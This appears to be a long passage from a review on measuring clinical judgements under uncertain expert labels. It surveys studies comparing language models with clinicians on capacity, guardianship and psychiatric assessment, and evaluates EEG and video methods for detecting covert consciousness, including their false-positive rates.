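To find errors that all the assessors share, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from the assessors. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* argues that developers who treat clinicians' judgements as the truth limit their models to clinicians' performance, and recommends training on outcomes such as death, or on what patients report. Its main example is a model that uses knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients report. Radiologists' grades for the severity of arthritis accounted for only 9% of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays evidently contained signs of painful damage that the standard grades left out, and training a model to reproduce those grades would not have rewarded it for detecting them.

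Later outcomes can play the same role for some vulnerability states. A patient who recovers may remember a conversation from a time when the doctors thought them unaware. But treatment decisions can affect which outcomes are observed. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient they consider vegetative, no later recovery can reveal a mistake. An outcome may also reflect something other than the state being judged. For example, a patient who regains consciousness may still have been unaware when doctors assessed them months earlier.

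Capacity has no such outcome. If the woman with the irregular heartbeat refuses her tablet, a stroke a year later wouldn't show that she was unable to decide, because capable people make choices that turn out badly. Staying well wouldn't show that she understood the risk either.

A machine can also be more accurate than its labellers by using signals they didn't have. An assessor who reads a transcript can't hear that the speaker is close to tears, and a nurse at the bedside can't see the brain's electrical activity. But if researchers test the machine against the labels, every aware patient whom only the machine detects will count as a false alarm.

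Researchers risk circular validation when they test a method against the same judgements it relies on or is meant to correct. Suppose they choose a brain signal because it separates patients whom examiners call conscious from those they call unconscious. If the signal later appears in a patient whom the examiners call unconscious, the researchers may conclude that the examiners were wrong. But the only evidence that the signal indicates consciousness is that it usually matches the examiners' judgement, and in this patient it doesn't. The problem is especially serious in consciousness research because patients can rarely tell researchers whether they are conscious.

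Dividing up the labellers can avoid a milder form of circularity. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates how well any program could predict the emotions that people see in written comments. If the same labels are used to estimate this limit and to score the program, the limit is fitted partly to their random errors. Inoshita therefore used some of each comment's labellers to estimate the limit and the others for the scoring. This removes random errors that the two groups don't share, but any bias they share would remain.

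### Agreement with an average

Researchers often measure how well a machine agrees with the average or majority view of several experts, then compare the result with how well the experts agree with one another. This favours the machine. If a machine were exactly as accurate as the three independent assessors, who are each 85% accurate, it would agree with the majority vote of all three in 80.7% of cases, while any two assessors would agree with each other in only 74.5%. The machine would score higher only because the majority vote contains fewer errors than any one assessor's answers.

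*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example. Two clinically trained raters and two language models, Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same 60 chatbot replies to distressed or worried people for how far each reply comforted the person, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the person's own view of it. The third column estimates how well another expert of equal quality would have matched the two raters' average. This estimate treats kappa as a correlation, which is roughly right for the weighted version used in the paper.

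| What the raters judged | Kappa between the two experts | Expected for a third expert, against their average | Qwen and Claude, against their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 and 0.72 |
| Offering another view | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 and 0.65 |
| Endorsing the person's view | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 and 0.65 |

On endorsement, both models agreed with the experts' average much better than the experts agreed with each other. Chi and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models outperformed the experts, since averaging removes some of each expert's quirks. By the estimate in the table, averaging explains only about a third of the gap. But with so few replies, the experts' kappa could plausibly be anything from 0.04 to 0.64. At 0.64, a third expert would be expected to score about 0.71, more than either model. On the other two measures, the models did worse than a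 third expert probably would have. A fairer test would have used several more experts and compared both the machine and each expert with the average of the others.

Passing this test would only show that a machine is closer to the experts' shared view, which may be mistaken. But Xu and colleagues prove that a machine's agreement with a set of labels can't exceed its real accuracy, as long as it gives the right answer more often than it repeats the error when a label is wrong. If its agreement is also higher than the average labeller's accuracy could possibly be, the machine must be more accurate than that labeller.

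Xu and colleagues checked the assumption with pictures of coloured shapes, for which the right answers were known and ten online workers supplied the labels. It held, but the machines had learned from computer-generated pictures and so had little opportunity to pick up the workers' mistakes. They then applied the method to a large test of whether one sentence follows from another. The average labeller could be at most 90.4% accurate, and the best model agreed with the combined labels on 91.9% of the examples. They conclude with over 99.9% confidence that the model was more accurate than the average labeller, if their assumptions hold. But a model trained on labels from similar people could have learned their common mistakes, in which case the key assumption might fail. The same doubt would apply to a machine trained on one hospital's capacity assessments and tested on others from the same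 hospital.

### Noise, missing information and thresholds

The remaining uncertainty has three sources, each needing a different remedy. One is noise, which arises when an assessor mishears an answer, is tired, or clicks the wrong box. Having several people label each case removes noise, as does training a machine on thousands of similar cases.

Some uncertainty remains because the signal lacks the necessary information. If 30% of the people who tell a chatbot they don't see the point of going on are in danger, a machine can at best estimate a 30% risk from those words alone. A million more labelled messages would make the estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show which senders are in danger. The chatbot would need other information to find that out, such as the answer to a follow-up question.

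Some of a program's error would remain however much similar data it was given, but the size of this irreducible share is hard to measure. Inoshita estimated it for a program that labels emotions in a large collection of comments, each labelled by an average of only 3.4 people. The estimates ranged from 38% to an impossible 103% of the program's error, depending on the statistical method. After allowing for labelling mistakes and taking the most cautious estimate, Inoshita concludes only that at least about 33% was irreducible. Even that figure applies only to these labellers, instructions and kind of text, and a program that could hear the writers speak might do better.

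The remaining uncertainty comes from thresholds that no fact settles. The Maudsley panel members who disagreed about patients with fluctuating insight hadn't misread the transcript, and a longer one might not have changed their minds. Plank (2022) points out in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* that machine learning usually treats differences between labellers as noise and assumes that a true answer exists.

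One disagreement can involve all three sources, but researchers can partly separate them. If an assessor gives a different answer when shown the same recording a month later, noise is the likely cause. If assessors agree once they have more information about the patient, the original material was probably incomplete, although the new information may just have swayed them all the same way. If they agree on every detail of what the patient said and still reach opposite verdicts, they are probably applying different thresholds. A machine trained on thousands of such verdicts could predict that 60% of assessors would find a patient has capacity, but somebody would still have to decide whether 60% is enough.

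## How closely do language models match experts?

Given a transcript of a psychiatric interview, the best language models can agree with an expert panel about as often as an average early-career clinician does. They do worse when the answer depends on something the text leaves out, or when they have to conduct the interview themselves. The verdict on a person can also change with the model used, and even with small details of the instructions.

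### Judging a case that specialists have written up

A Turkish court considering guardianship for an adult can ask a board of three specialists, in forensic medicine, psychiatry and neurology, for a recommendation. Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, tested whether three language models would make the same recommendations as the board in 234 such cases from one hospital. Guardianship is a broader question than the decision-making capacity doctors assess on a ward, because it concerns a person's affairs in general rather than one decision.

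Two forensic specialists turned each file into a standard summary without seeing the board's conclusion. They left out phrases that would have revealed the answer, such as a statement that the person couldn't manage their own affairs. Each model received the summary and four articles of the Turkish Civil Code, and had to choose one of the articles or "no guardianship". The table shows how often each model agreed with the board.

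| Board's recommendation | Cases | Gemini 3 Pro | ChatGPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardianship because of mental illness or deficiency (Article 405) | 154 | 95.5% | 97.4% | 92.9% |
| Guardianship at the person's own request, because of old age, disability or serious illness (Article 408) | 27 | 29.6% | 29.6% | 22.2% |
| A legal adviser for major transactions (Article 429) | 18 | 77.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
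| No guardianship | 34 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| All cases, including one under Article 406 (addiction or reckless spending) | 234 | 86.3% | 82.5% | 79.5% |

Agreement between the models and the board, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. The board recommended Article 405 in 65.8% of cases, so a program that always gave that answer would have agreed with the board that often. All three models clearly did better.

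A rule based only on diagnosis would have come much closer, matching the board in roughly 78–80% of cases. The board recommended Article 405 for 91% of people with dementia and 96% of those with moderate or severe intellectual disability, a legal adviser for 75% of people with mild intellectual disability, and no guardianship for 62% of those without a diagnosis. The rule follows these patterns and chooses Article 405 for everyone else. It benefits from hindsight because it comes from the same cases, but it suggests that a model could have reached most of its score using only the diagnosis.

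The models did worst on Article 408, which applies only if the person asks for a guardian. The court files didn't consistently record whether the person had asked, so the summaries given to the models left out this deciding fact. By the published percentages, the models together misclassified Article 408 cases 59 times, almost always as Article 405, which doesn't require a request. Aydogan and colleagues call this a clinically and ethically significant failure, because it replaces a measure the person asked for with one imposed on them. They suspect that the models also gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities a person still had.

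These errors alone mean that each model recommended Article 405 for about a quarter of the 80 people for whom the board had not. That is hard to reconcile with the 82–90% specificity the paper reports for Article 405.

When the researchers repeated the test a month later with the same wording, each model gave the same answer in 94–97% of cases. They didn't check whether rephrasing the summaries would change the answers. The models gave no probabilities. The researchers calculated calibration from a statistical model they had fitted to the answers, so the good calibration results don't show that a language model could tell which of its answers were doubtful.

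Specialists had also made the observations in the summaries. The sample summary describes a 72-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who had difficulty following the interview and whose insight and judgement were impaired, which somebody had to meet her to find out. Gemini's 86.3% measures how well it converted such findings into a legal category. There is no figure for how well other specialists would have done with the same summaries.

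Models also have to interpret vague legal terms, which different professions may understand differently. Polish disability boards decide whether someone needs constant or long-term care because they can't meet their "basic life needs" alone. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) put this question to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, using fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism and ADHD. The models granted support about as often as the physicians and less often than the psychologists. Most physicians and models took basic needs to mean things like eating, washing and dressing, whereas most psychologists included communication and relationships. These models would therefore look accurate if they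 were judged against the physicians, but would seem to miss many people who need help if they were judged against the psychologists.

Wodziński and colleagues also report no relation between decisions about support and ratings of how well people functioned, for either the experts or the models, and conclude that both groups judged inconsistently. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the samples were small and the analysis seems to have compared each rater's total number of approvals with their ratings. A rater could still have granted support to exactly the people they rated lowest. The models scored much higher than the experts on a questionnaire about willingness to admit error, but their answers were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were.

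### Clinicians and models make different errors

A transcript is closer to raw evidence than a specialist's summary is. For *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026), Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues filmed three psychiatric interviews in which a person trained to play patients improvised depression, mania and schizophrenia. Three senior psychiatrists watched the films and agreed on a rating for each of the 100 symptoms in a checklist common in German-speaking psychiatry. They could rate a symptom as present, absent, or "not assessable" if the interview didn't provide enough information.

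The researchers then compared ten language models with 108 clinicians from three German hospitals. The clinicians, most of them early in their careers, watched the films, while the models had only the transcripts.

On average, two clinicians gave the same rating 65.4% of the time. Their mean accuracy against the panel was 0.68, with individual scores from 0.36 to 0.89. The best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 0.72. GPT-5.1 scored slightly higher than the average clinician for depression (0.81 against 0.79) and schizophrenia (0.60 against 0.58), and by a wider margin for mania (0.76 against 0.68). None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for three comparisons.

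Only one of the other eight models beat the clinicians' mean under the same conditions, and the weakest scored 0.49. Lenz and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 for the main comparison after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that this inflates its score.

The researchers also compared GPT-5.1's errors with those in the clinicians' most common rating of each symptom. There were 300 ratings, 100 for each interview.

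| Type of error | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians' most common rating |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm: rated an absent symptom as present | 9 | 14 |
| Miss: rated a present symptom as absent | 5 | 6 |
| Answered "not assessable" when the panel had given a definite rating | 37 | 5 |
| Gave a definite rating when the panel had answered "not assessable" | 33 | 44 |
| All errors | 84 | 69 |

By this count, the most common rating among 39 to 53 clinicians was correct 77% of the time, against 72% for GPT-5.1. The average clinician scored lower than GPT-5.1, but using the most common rating cancels out many individual mistakes. Hospitals can't do this in practice, because about forty clinicians would have to watch every interview.

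The clinicians tended to fill gaps in the evidence, while GPT-5.1 more often rated a symptom "not assessable". This was sensible in some cases, because nine of the symptoms, including restlessness and blunted emotional expression, depend largely on seeing the patient. GPT-5.1 rated those nine "not assessable" 63% of the time, but it also used this rating more than the clinicians did for the other 91 symptoms (19.4% against 11.4%).

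In a clinic, an unnecessary "not assessable" might only lead to a follow-up question, whereas a missed symptom could leave a patient without treatment. GPT-5.1's extra errors were therefore mostly of the less harmful kind. But it also gave a definite answer 33 times when the panel thought the interview didn't support one, so a clinician couldn't rely on it to point out all the missing information.

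Since the two groups erred differently, a model might be useful as a second opinion. The researchers simulated this with 2,091 pairs of clinicians, who disagreed on 35.5% of ratings. When GPT-5.1 settled the disagreement, the result was correct 69% of the time for depression, 71% for mania and 52% for schizophrenia. When a board-certified clinician settled it, the figures were 63%, 68% and 59%. Both did better than choosing one of the two ratings at random (41–46%), but that is a weak baseline because at most one of two conflicting ratings can be right. Only three to nine board-certified clinicians rated each film. Because the study used three interviews and one performer, it is better evidence about the kinds of error than about who is more accurate.

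### The same interview, different raters

A clinic that wants a model to rate depression has to choose the model, write the instructions and decide how to turn the answers into a score. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, tested how much these choices matter. Lin combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring methods to make 880 "raters", and had them all score the same 189 interviews. The participants had filled in an eight-question depression questionnaire beforehand, and 30% scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for a positive screen.

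If the raters measured depression well, most of the variation in their scores would come from differences between participants. Stable differences between participants explained only 10.5% of the variation, while the choice of model explained 30.0%. Much of the rest came from other features of the rater, such as the answer format and how each model responded to it.

Still, 540 of the 880 raters ranked people fairly well, with an AUC of at least 0.70. Yet two of these raters, drawn at random, gave opposite verdicts on 40% of participants on average, mainly because some raters scored everyone more severely than others. The table shows how much this matters for two typical raters with almost the same AUC. The false alarms in it are calculated from the other figures.

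| Per 100 people, 30 of whom screen positive on the questionnaire | Rater using Qwen2.5 7B | Rater using Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Misses | 14 | 1 |
| False alarms | 8 | 51 |

Some choices that affected these numbers had no clinical meaning. In one format, the models answered with letters, where A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day". Reversing the letters changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. Running a compressed version of the same model with different software changed a median of 21% of decisions.

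Lin included many raters that no clinic would use, the worst with an AUC of 0.34, which could have inflated disagreement. Among the 75 raters whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity all reached 0.70, pairs disagreed on only 12% of participants, but identifying those raters required the questionnaire results for everyone. Lin also selected 44 raters with sensible instructions and scoring, without looking at their performance, and these disagreed on 31%. A clinic choosing a model without local data is in a similar position. The main result also held in 86 new interviews, where raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 again disagreed on 40% of participants.

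The models were small by current standards, with at most 21 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning first. Larger models ranked people better but were no better calibrated. Lin did not test the leading commercial models, which may be less sensitive to such details. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so it is unclear whether the models' ratings disagree more than people's would.

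Training a model for the task seems to help a lot. In *The MADRS Pipeline*, Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,100 recorded interviews from depression drug trials. Clinicians had asked scripted questions about ten symptoms, and expert reviewers had scored the interviews. In 251 other interviews, the model's total scores had a rank correlation of 0.867 with the reviewers'. Every symptom came up because the questions were scripted, and the model could learn from the training examples how severely the reviewers scored. However, a correlation alone doesn't show that the model would flag the right number of people. Fodor and colleagues work for Clario, which provides services to clinical trials.

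### What 40 questionnaires can repair

A clinic could correct a rater that is too severe or too lenient by giving the questionnaire to some of its own patients. Lin simulated this with 40 participants at a time. One method moved each rater's cut-off until the rater flagged about as many of the 40 as the questionnaire did. For example, if 12 of the 40 screened positive on the questionnaire, the cut-off would go just below the rater's twelfth-highest score.

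Lin then tested the adjusted raters on the other participants. Average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%, a large improvement for little effort. But about 70% of participants screened negative, so a program that never flagged anyone would have been right about 70% of the time. The raters were well below that figure before the adjustment and slightly above it afterward.

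The remaining disagreement is harder to remove, because moving a cut-off changes how many people a rater flags but not the order in which it ranks them. When Lin made good raters flag the same number of people, pairs of them still disagreed on 18% of participants. If a clinic had a fixed number of appointments and used two such raters to choose who got them, about 30% of the names on each list would be missing from the other.

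Lower disagreement can also come with lower sensitivity. Another recalibration method, linear regression, reduced disagreement to 16%, but the typical rater then detected only 42% of people with a positive screen. A cut-off low enough to keep at least 80% of the positives among the 40 raised sensitivity to 78% in the other participants, with 27% disagreement.

Lin also tested deferring cases to a person when the recalibrated raters disagreed. The system decided a case only if at least 80% of the raters agreed. It decided 71% of cases, and its accuracy on these was 86%, compared with 78% when a majority vote decided every case.

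The system deferred people with a positive screen more often (21 of 45) than people with a negative one (22 of 104). This could be useful if a clinician saw all 43 deferred people soon, since nearly half of them had screened positive. If deferral meant a long wait, the delay would more often affect the people most likely to need help.

The system's errors in the cases it did decide are the greater danger. It detected only 56% of the 24 people who screened positive and whose cases it didn't defer, so at least 80% of the raters agreed on the wrong answer for about 10 of them. A clinician who reviewed only the disputed cases would never have seen these people. In the smaller set of new interviews, sensitivity among the decided cases was higher, at 70%. Most of the gain in accuracy came from leaving out difficult cases rather than from voting, since single raters were correct for 83% of the people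 on whom the group agreed.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript leaves out facial expressions, gestures and tone of voice. In the schizophrenia interview filmed by Lenz and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated none of the nine visual symptoms correctly. But excluding these symptoms raised its accuracy only from 0.60 to 0.66, and the clinicians, who could see the patient, also had their lowest scores on this interview. The lack of visual information therefore explains only part of the difficulty.

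Judging people by their words is also unfair to those who have trouble with language. In *Testamentary capacity assessment in dementia using artificial intelligence*, Economou and Kontos (2023) propose a system that would analyse how people explain the decisions in their wills, but warn that a language disorder would invalidate the method. A person with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, may have good reasons for a decision but be unable to put them into words. A system that analyses only the words could wrongly rate that person's reasoning as poor.

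Transcripts also reflect the interviewer's judgement. When Lin gave the models only the interviewer's side of the conversation, the median AUC was 0.59. This is only slightly better than chance, but interviewers do ask different follow-up questions when an answer worries them. If a clinician's suspicions shape the questions, a model that agrees with the clinician may partly be picking up those suspicions.

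The makers of all the commercial models in these studies have since released newer ones. Newer models may well draw better conclusions from the same text, and the gap on Article 408 might shrink if they were more careful about restricting people's rights. But a transcript leaves out whatever nobody recorded, and any model could get that information only by asking for it.

### Can models conduct the interview?

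*MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with eight human experts and 14 medical trainees. All of them had to interview simulated patients, request examinations, write notes and make diagnoses. The simulated patients also ran on language models and were built from 1,193 real psychiatric records. The table shows how the two models with the highest average scores compared with the experts and trainees.

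| Score out of 100 | Experts | Trainees | GPT-5.5 | Baichuan-M2 (medical model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded information that the interview brought out | 82 | 78 | 69 | 51 |
| Recorded examinations that the interviewer requested | 92 | 71 | 23 | 25 |
| Recorded information included in the notes | 89 | 83 | 45 | 51 |
| Identifying the broad type of disorder | 91 | 81 | 70 | 81 |
| Identifying the specific disorder | 83 | 73 | 50 | 43 |

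Across the five measures, GPT-5.5 averaged about 36 points below the experts and about 26 below the trainees. The comparison on examinations may be partly unfair, because the reference was whatever the original hospitals had ordered, and clinicians may know those routines better. The gaps in interviewing and diagnosis are harder to dismiss.

GPT-5.5 elicited 85% of the information about patients' main complaints and the history of their illness, but only 56% of the information about their mental status, which includes mood, thinking and perception. Patients usually volunteer what is bothering them, but an interviewer often has to look for signs of disordered thinking. In one case, a simulated patient mentioned anxiety and strange sounds. GPT-5.5 asked whether the sounds were like whispering in the ear or came from outside, and eventually elicited 76% of the mental status information. A smaller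 model, Qwen3-14B, expressed sympathy and asked the patient to say more, and elicited 12%. An evaluation model rated Qwen3-14B's reply as much more empathetic. People who judge chatbots by how caring they sound could therefore prefer one that misses a hallucination.

Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, gave a later model, GPT-5.6 Terra, more support by letting it keep private notes, consult 60 short guides written by experts, and look up diagnostic criteria. Its first choice of diagnosis was right for 60.5% of 81 simulated patients, compared with 51.9% with only basic instructions. Two psychology experts interviewed 30 patients from the same simulator, with the same limit of 16 exchanges, and diagnosed 29 correctly (97%). The experts and the model saw different cases, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

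The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Terra interview 101 adult volunteers. Two psychologists read the transcripts and decided whether each one supported any diagnosis. The system agreed with them in 39 of 49 cases (79.6%) when it had the extra support and in 34 of 52 (65.4%) when it had basic instructions. In groups this small, the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11 on a standard chi-square test).

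This comparison also can't reveal a poor interview. The psychologists judged only what was in the transcript, so if the model never asked a volunteer about hearing voices, they would have had no more evidence of a hallucination than the model did. Both would then conclude that the transcript supported no diagnosis, and their agreement would count as a success. To find such misses, Mohammadi and colleagues would need clinicians to interview the same volunteers.

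## Can cameras and brain recordings find consciousness that examiners miss?

An examiner can detect awareness only if the patient moves. Some patients with brain injuries understand speech but can't move in response, or move too slightly for anyone to notice. To find them, researchers record patients' brain activity or film their faces while they hear commands. Both methods have found apparent responses in patients whom examiners thought unresponsive. But researchers have trouble telling real responses from chance ones, because they have no better test to check them against.

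### The command test

In the command test, researchers ask a patient to imagine an action, such as opening and closing a hand or playing tennis, and later to rest. They repeat this many times while recording the brain's electrical activity with EEG or its blood flow with functional MRI. A computer then checks whether the recordings made after the two instructions differ by more than chance would explain. With EEG, it may compare the strength of the brain's rhythms at each electrode, or it may train a classifier on some of the recordings and test whether the classifier can distinguish imagining from resting in the others.

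To pass, a patient has to understand the instruction, remember it and keep following it for minutes at a time. A reflex is unlikely to produce this, so a genuine pass is strong evidence of awareness. A fail is much weaker evidence that awareness is absent, because an aware patient can fail for many reasons.

Researchers use the term "cognitive motor dissociation" for patients who pass this test but don't respond to commands at the bedside. The 96 experts surveyed for *Consensus on covert awareness* preferred "covert awareness".

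*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study. Six specialist centres tested 353 adults with functional MRI, EEG or both, usually within a day or two of a bedside examination with the CRS-R. Of the 241 who neither followed commands nor spoke intelligibly at the bedside, 60 (25%) passed the fMRI or EEG test. The table's breakdown of these patients is calculated from the published percentages.

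| Result of the bedside examination | Patients | Passed the EEG or MRI test |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | About 140 | About 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious, but no response to commands | About 101 | About 32 (32%) |
| Followed commands or spoke | 112 | 43 (38%) |

About half of the 60 had therefore already shown some sign of awareness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes. In these patients, the test revealed a previously unseen ability to follow commands. A good examiner would have considered the other half unaware.

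The last row shows that the test missed 69 of the 112 patients (62%) who had responded at the bedside. Some healthy volunteers failed it too. The centres had tested them in groups of 5 to 16, with pass rates from 70% to 100%. Bodien and colleagues suggest that imagining an action for minutes takes more memory and attention than following a single command at the bedside. The centres also set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false alarms, which increases the number of misses.

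EEG and MRI mostly picked out different patients. Among the 122 patients who had both tests, agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.02–0.04). Patients' awareness may have changed between the two tests, or the tests may measure different abilities. Frequent misses or false alarms would also lower agreement. The share of patients with cognitive motor dissociation ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. The centres recruited different patients and used different tasks and analyses, so nobody can say how much of this range comes from differences between patients.

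The 25% figure also can't be applied to all unresponsive patients, because many of the participants had survived for months and had access to a specialist centre, and some had families who sought out the research.

Newer versions of the test are easier to use at the bedside. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy, for example, uses portable equipment to track blood oxygen near the brain's surface with light. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* reports that 7 of 50 patients without behavioural signs of awareness passed a command test using this method. These seven were more likely than the others to have a good outcome. In October 2026, Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* announced that unresponsive patients in intensive care had controlled a computer tone through standard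 EEG. If patients could use such a tone to answer questions, and a relative could check the answers, that would be much better evidence of consciousness than a statistical difference between imagining and resting.

### Movements too small to see

Other patients may be able to move, but too slightly for a nurse to notice. Cheng, Swarna and colleagues (2025), in *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*, describe SeeMe, a system that looks for these movements on video. They tested it on 37 patients who had arrived at a New York hospital in a coma.

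A camera at the end of the bed films the patient's face, and software tracks individual pores with a resolution of about 0.2 mm. After a minute of rest, headphones play one of three commands ten times, 30 to 45 seconds apart: "open your eyes", "stick out your tongue" or "show me a smile". For each repetition, the software measures whether the relevant part of the face moves more than it did at rest. It counts the patient as responsive if this happens at least three times out of ten.

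SeeMe detected a response to "open your eyes" in 30 of the 36 patients with usable videos, while clinicians recorded eye-opening in 25. On average, SeeMe first detected a response 9.1 days after the injury, and clinicians first recorded one 13.2 days after. Of the 30 patients, SeeMe detected movement before clinicians in 16, on the same day in 11, and later in 3.

Cheng and colleagues also had two medical students watch the videos without knowing SeeMe's results. The students agreed on 82.5% of ratings, but chance alone would have produced about 69% agreement, so kappa was only 0.44. On average, they saw a response to 2.8 of every ten commands, even though one student's "yes" was enough to count, while SeeMe detected a response to 5.4. The extra responses could be real movements too small to see, or twitches that happened to follow a command. The students' ratings can't settle this, because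 SeeMe is supposed to detect movements that people overlook.

Chance movements could cause false alarms under the three-out-of-ten rule. Suppose a patient made a chance movement large enough to count after one command in ten. The chance of three or more in a video would be about 7%. The patients had about seven usable eye videos each, so the chance of at least one false alarm per patient would be about 40%. The real rate of chance movements may be far lower. Researchers could measure it by running the software on videos filmed while the headphones were silent. Cheng and colleagues say that formal figures for sensitivity and specificity are still to come.

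### Does a movement after a command show awareness?

Even a real response to a voice may be a reflex. Patients whom the CRS-R classes as vegetative can still open their eyes or startle at a noise. Clinicians in the SeeMe study looked for eye-opening, either spontaneous or in response to speech, which shows that a patient is awake but not necessarily aware. SeeMe's 4.1-day lead over the clinicians was therefore a lead in detecting arousal.

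The mouth commands are more informative because people don't normally stick out their tongues in reaction to noise. SeeMe detected mouth movements in 16 of 17 patients, and for seven of them the team could compare the timing with the first command the patient followed at the bedside. SeeMe detected movement 8.3 days earlier on average, but it was earlier in only five of the seven. Few patients had usable videos because breathing tubes often hid the mouth.

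Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the movements matched the commands by training a classifier to identify, from the facial movement, which of the three commands the patient had heard. It was right for 81% of the eye commands, 37% of the tongue commands and 47% of the smile commands, or 65% overall. A program that always answered "open your eyes" would have been right about 58% of the time, because that was the eye command's share of the usable videos. If patients simply opened their eyes whenever they heard a voice, the classifier would also do well on the eye command and badly on the others.

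The patients' later outcomes provide some evidence that the movements showed awareness. Patients with larger and more frequent movements tended to have better outcomes at discharge. Five patients responded according to SeeMe but never followed a command at the bedside during the study, and three of them regained consciousness before leaving hospital. The movements therefore seem related to recovery, but a patient with a milder injury might both twitch more and recover sooner without having been aware when they twitched.

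### Positive results without a command

In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) measured how often ten published EEG analyses give false alarms by running them on patients who had received no commands. They took ordinary hospital recordings, marked the times at which each published study would have given its commands, and ran the analysis as if the patients had heard them, so every positive result was false.

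Seven analyses gave positive results for between 0% and 6.9% of patients. These percentages are out of 974 patients or, for some analyses, the smaller number with suitable recordings. The other three did much worse. Goldfine's 2011 test compares the strength of brain rhythms during commands and rest. Guger's 2018 method is designed to detect the brain's response to vibrations on the skin that patients are told to count. Du Bois's 2026 method selects patients for training with a brain–computer interface, so a positive result is not a diagnosis of awareness.

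| Analysis | Hospital patients | New hospital patients | Coma after cardiac arrest | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfine | 23.3% | 22.9% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Du Bois | 22.2% | 24.8% | 27.3% | 38.4% |
| Guger | 13.8% | 12.5% | 14.0% | 15.2% |

Gorenshtein and colleagues fixed every rule before they analysed the new patients, so the high rates in those patients can't come from adjusting the analysis to the data. The results for the comatose patients are especially worrying because they were recorded about 24 hours after cardiac arrest, and a false sign of awareness could influence a decision about life support within days.

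Each analysis had a different problem. Goldfine's test takes several estimates of the brain's rhythms from the period after each command and treats them as independent, but estimates from the same period tend to resemble each other. In these recordings, the true variance was typically 3.9 times what it would be if the estimates were independent, which roughly doubles the margin of error. The test never gave a positive result on random noise, which doesn't have this dependence.

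Du Bois's method tries many settings and moments and keeps the best result. It then compares the highest accuracy in a long task period with the highest in a short rest period. Because the task period is longer, it has more chances to produce a high value, even in random noise.

Guger's calculation is correct, but its threshold is low. The computer guesses ten times which of eight possibilities is right, and each guess has a one-in-eight chance of being right by luck. A patient passes with more than 23% correct, which means at least three of the ten guesses. The chance of that happening by luck is about 12%, close to the rate in the table.

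Repeating the test makes this much worse. Under Guger's published rule, a patient passes by passing either of two runs, and 24.5% of patients did so. Among 639 patients with seven runs each, the share with at least one pass rose from 14.1% after one run to 62.9% after seven. Doctors have good reason to repeat the test, since awareness fluctuates and a single examination misses many patients, but the threshold has to become stricter as the number of runs increases.

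### The correction, and why seven analyses did well

Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected Goldfine's test by treating each command, with all its estimates, as a single unit. They settled on this change before testing it on patients they had not used to develop it. The share of false positives fell from 22.9% to 0.8% in the new hospital patients and from 11.5% to 2.4% in the comatose patients.

A test that is never positive has no false positives, so the researchers also checked the corrected version on 61 sessions in which stroke patients alternated between resting and imagining a hand movement. It was positive in 93.4% of the sessions, compared with 98.4% for the original. In a harder task, 47 other stroke patients imagined moving either the left or the right hand, and the corrected version could tell the two apart in only 4.3% of them. It seems to detect that a patient is engaged in a task,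 but not which action the patient is imagining. This may be enough to detect awareness, provided that the rest and task periods don't differ in other ways, such as in the sounds the patient hears.

Du Bois's method, which tries to tell which of two things a patient is imagining, had a simpler fix. Its publication describes a permutation test, which shuffles the labels for the two things many times and checks how often the shuffled data give an equally good result. When Gorenshtein and colleagues also required patients to pass this test, false positives among the hospital patients fell from 22.2% to 2.3%.

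The other seven analyses did well for different reasons. Several already used permutation tests, one required accuracy above a 99% limit, and another required three separate tests to be positive. The researchers also helped by using the version that produced the fewest positives wherever a publication did not fully specify a step. Depending on the version, between one and four of the ten analyses exceeded 5% by a statistically significant margin.

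A low rate of false positives does not make an analysis accurate either. One of the seven, an earlier method of Guger's, gave a positive result for only 9 of 47 awake stroke patients who had been asked to imagine moving a hand.

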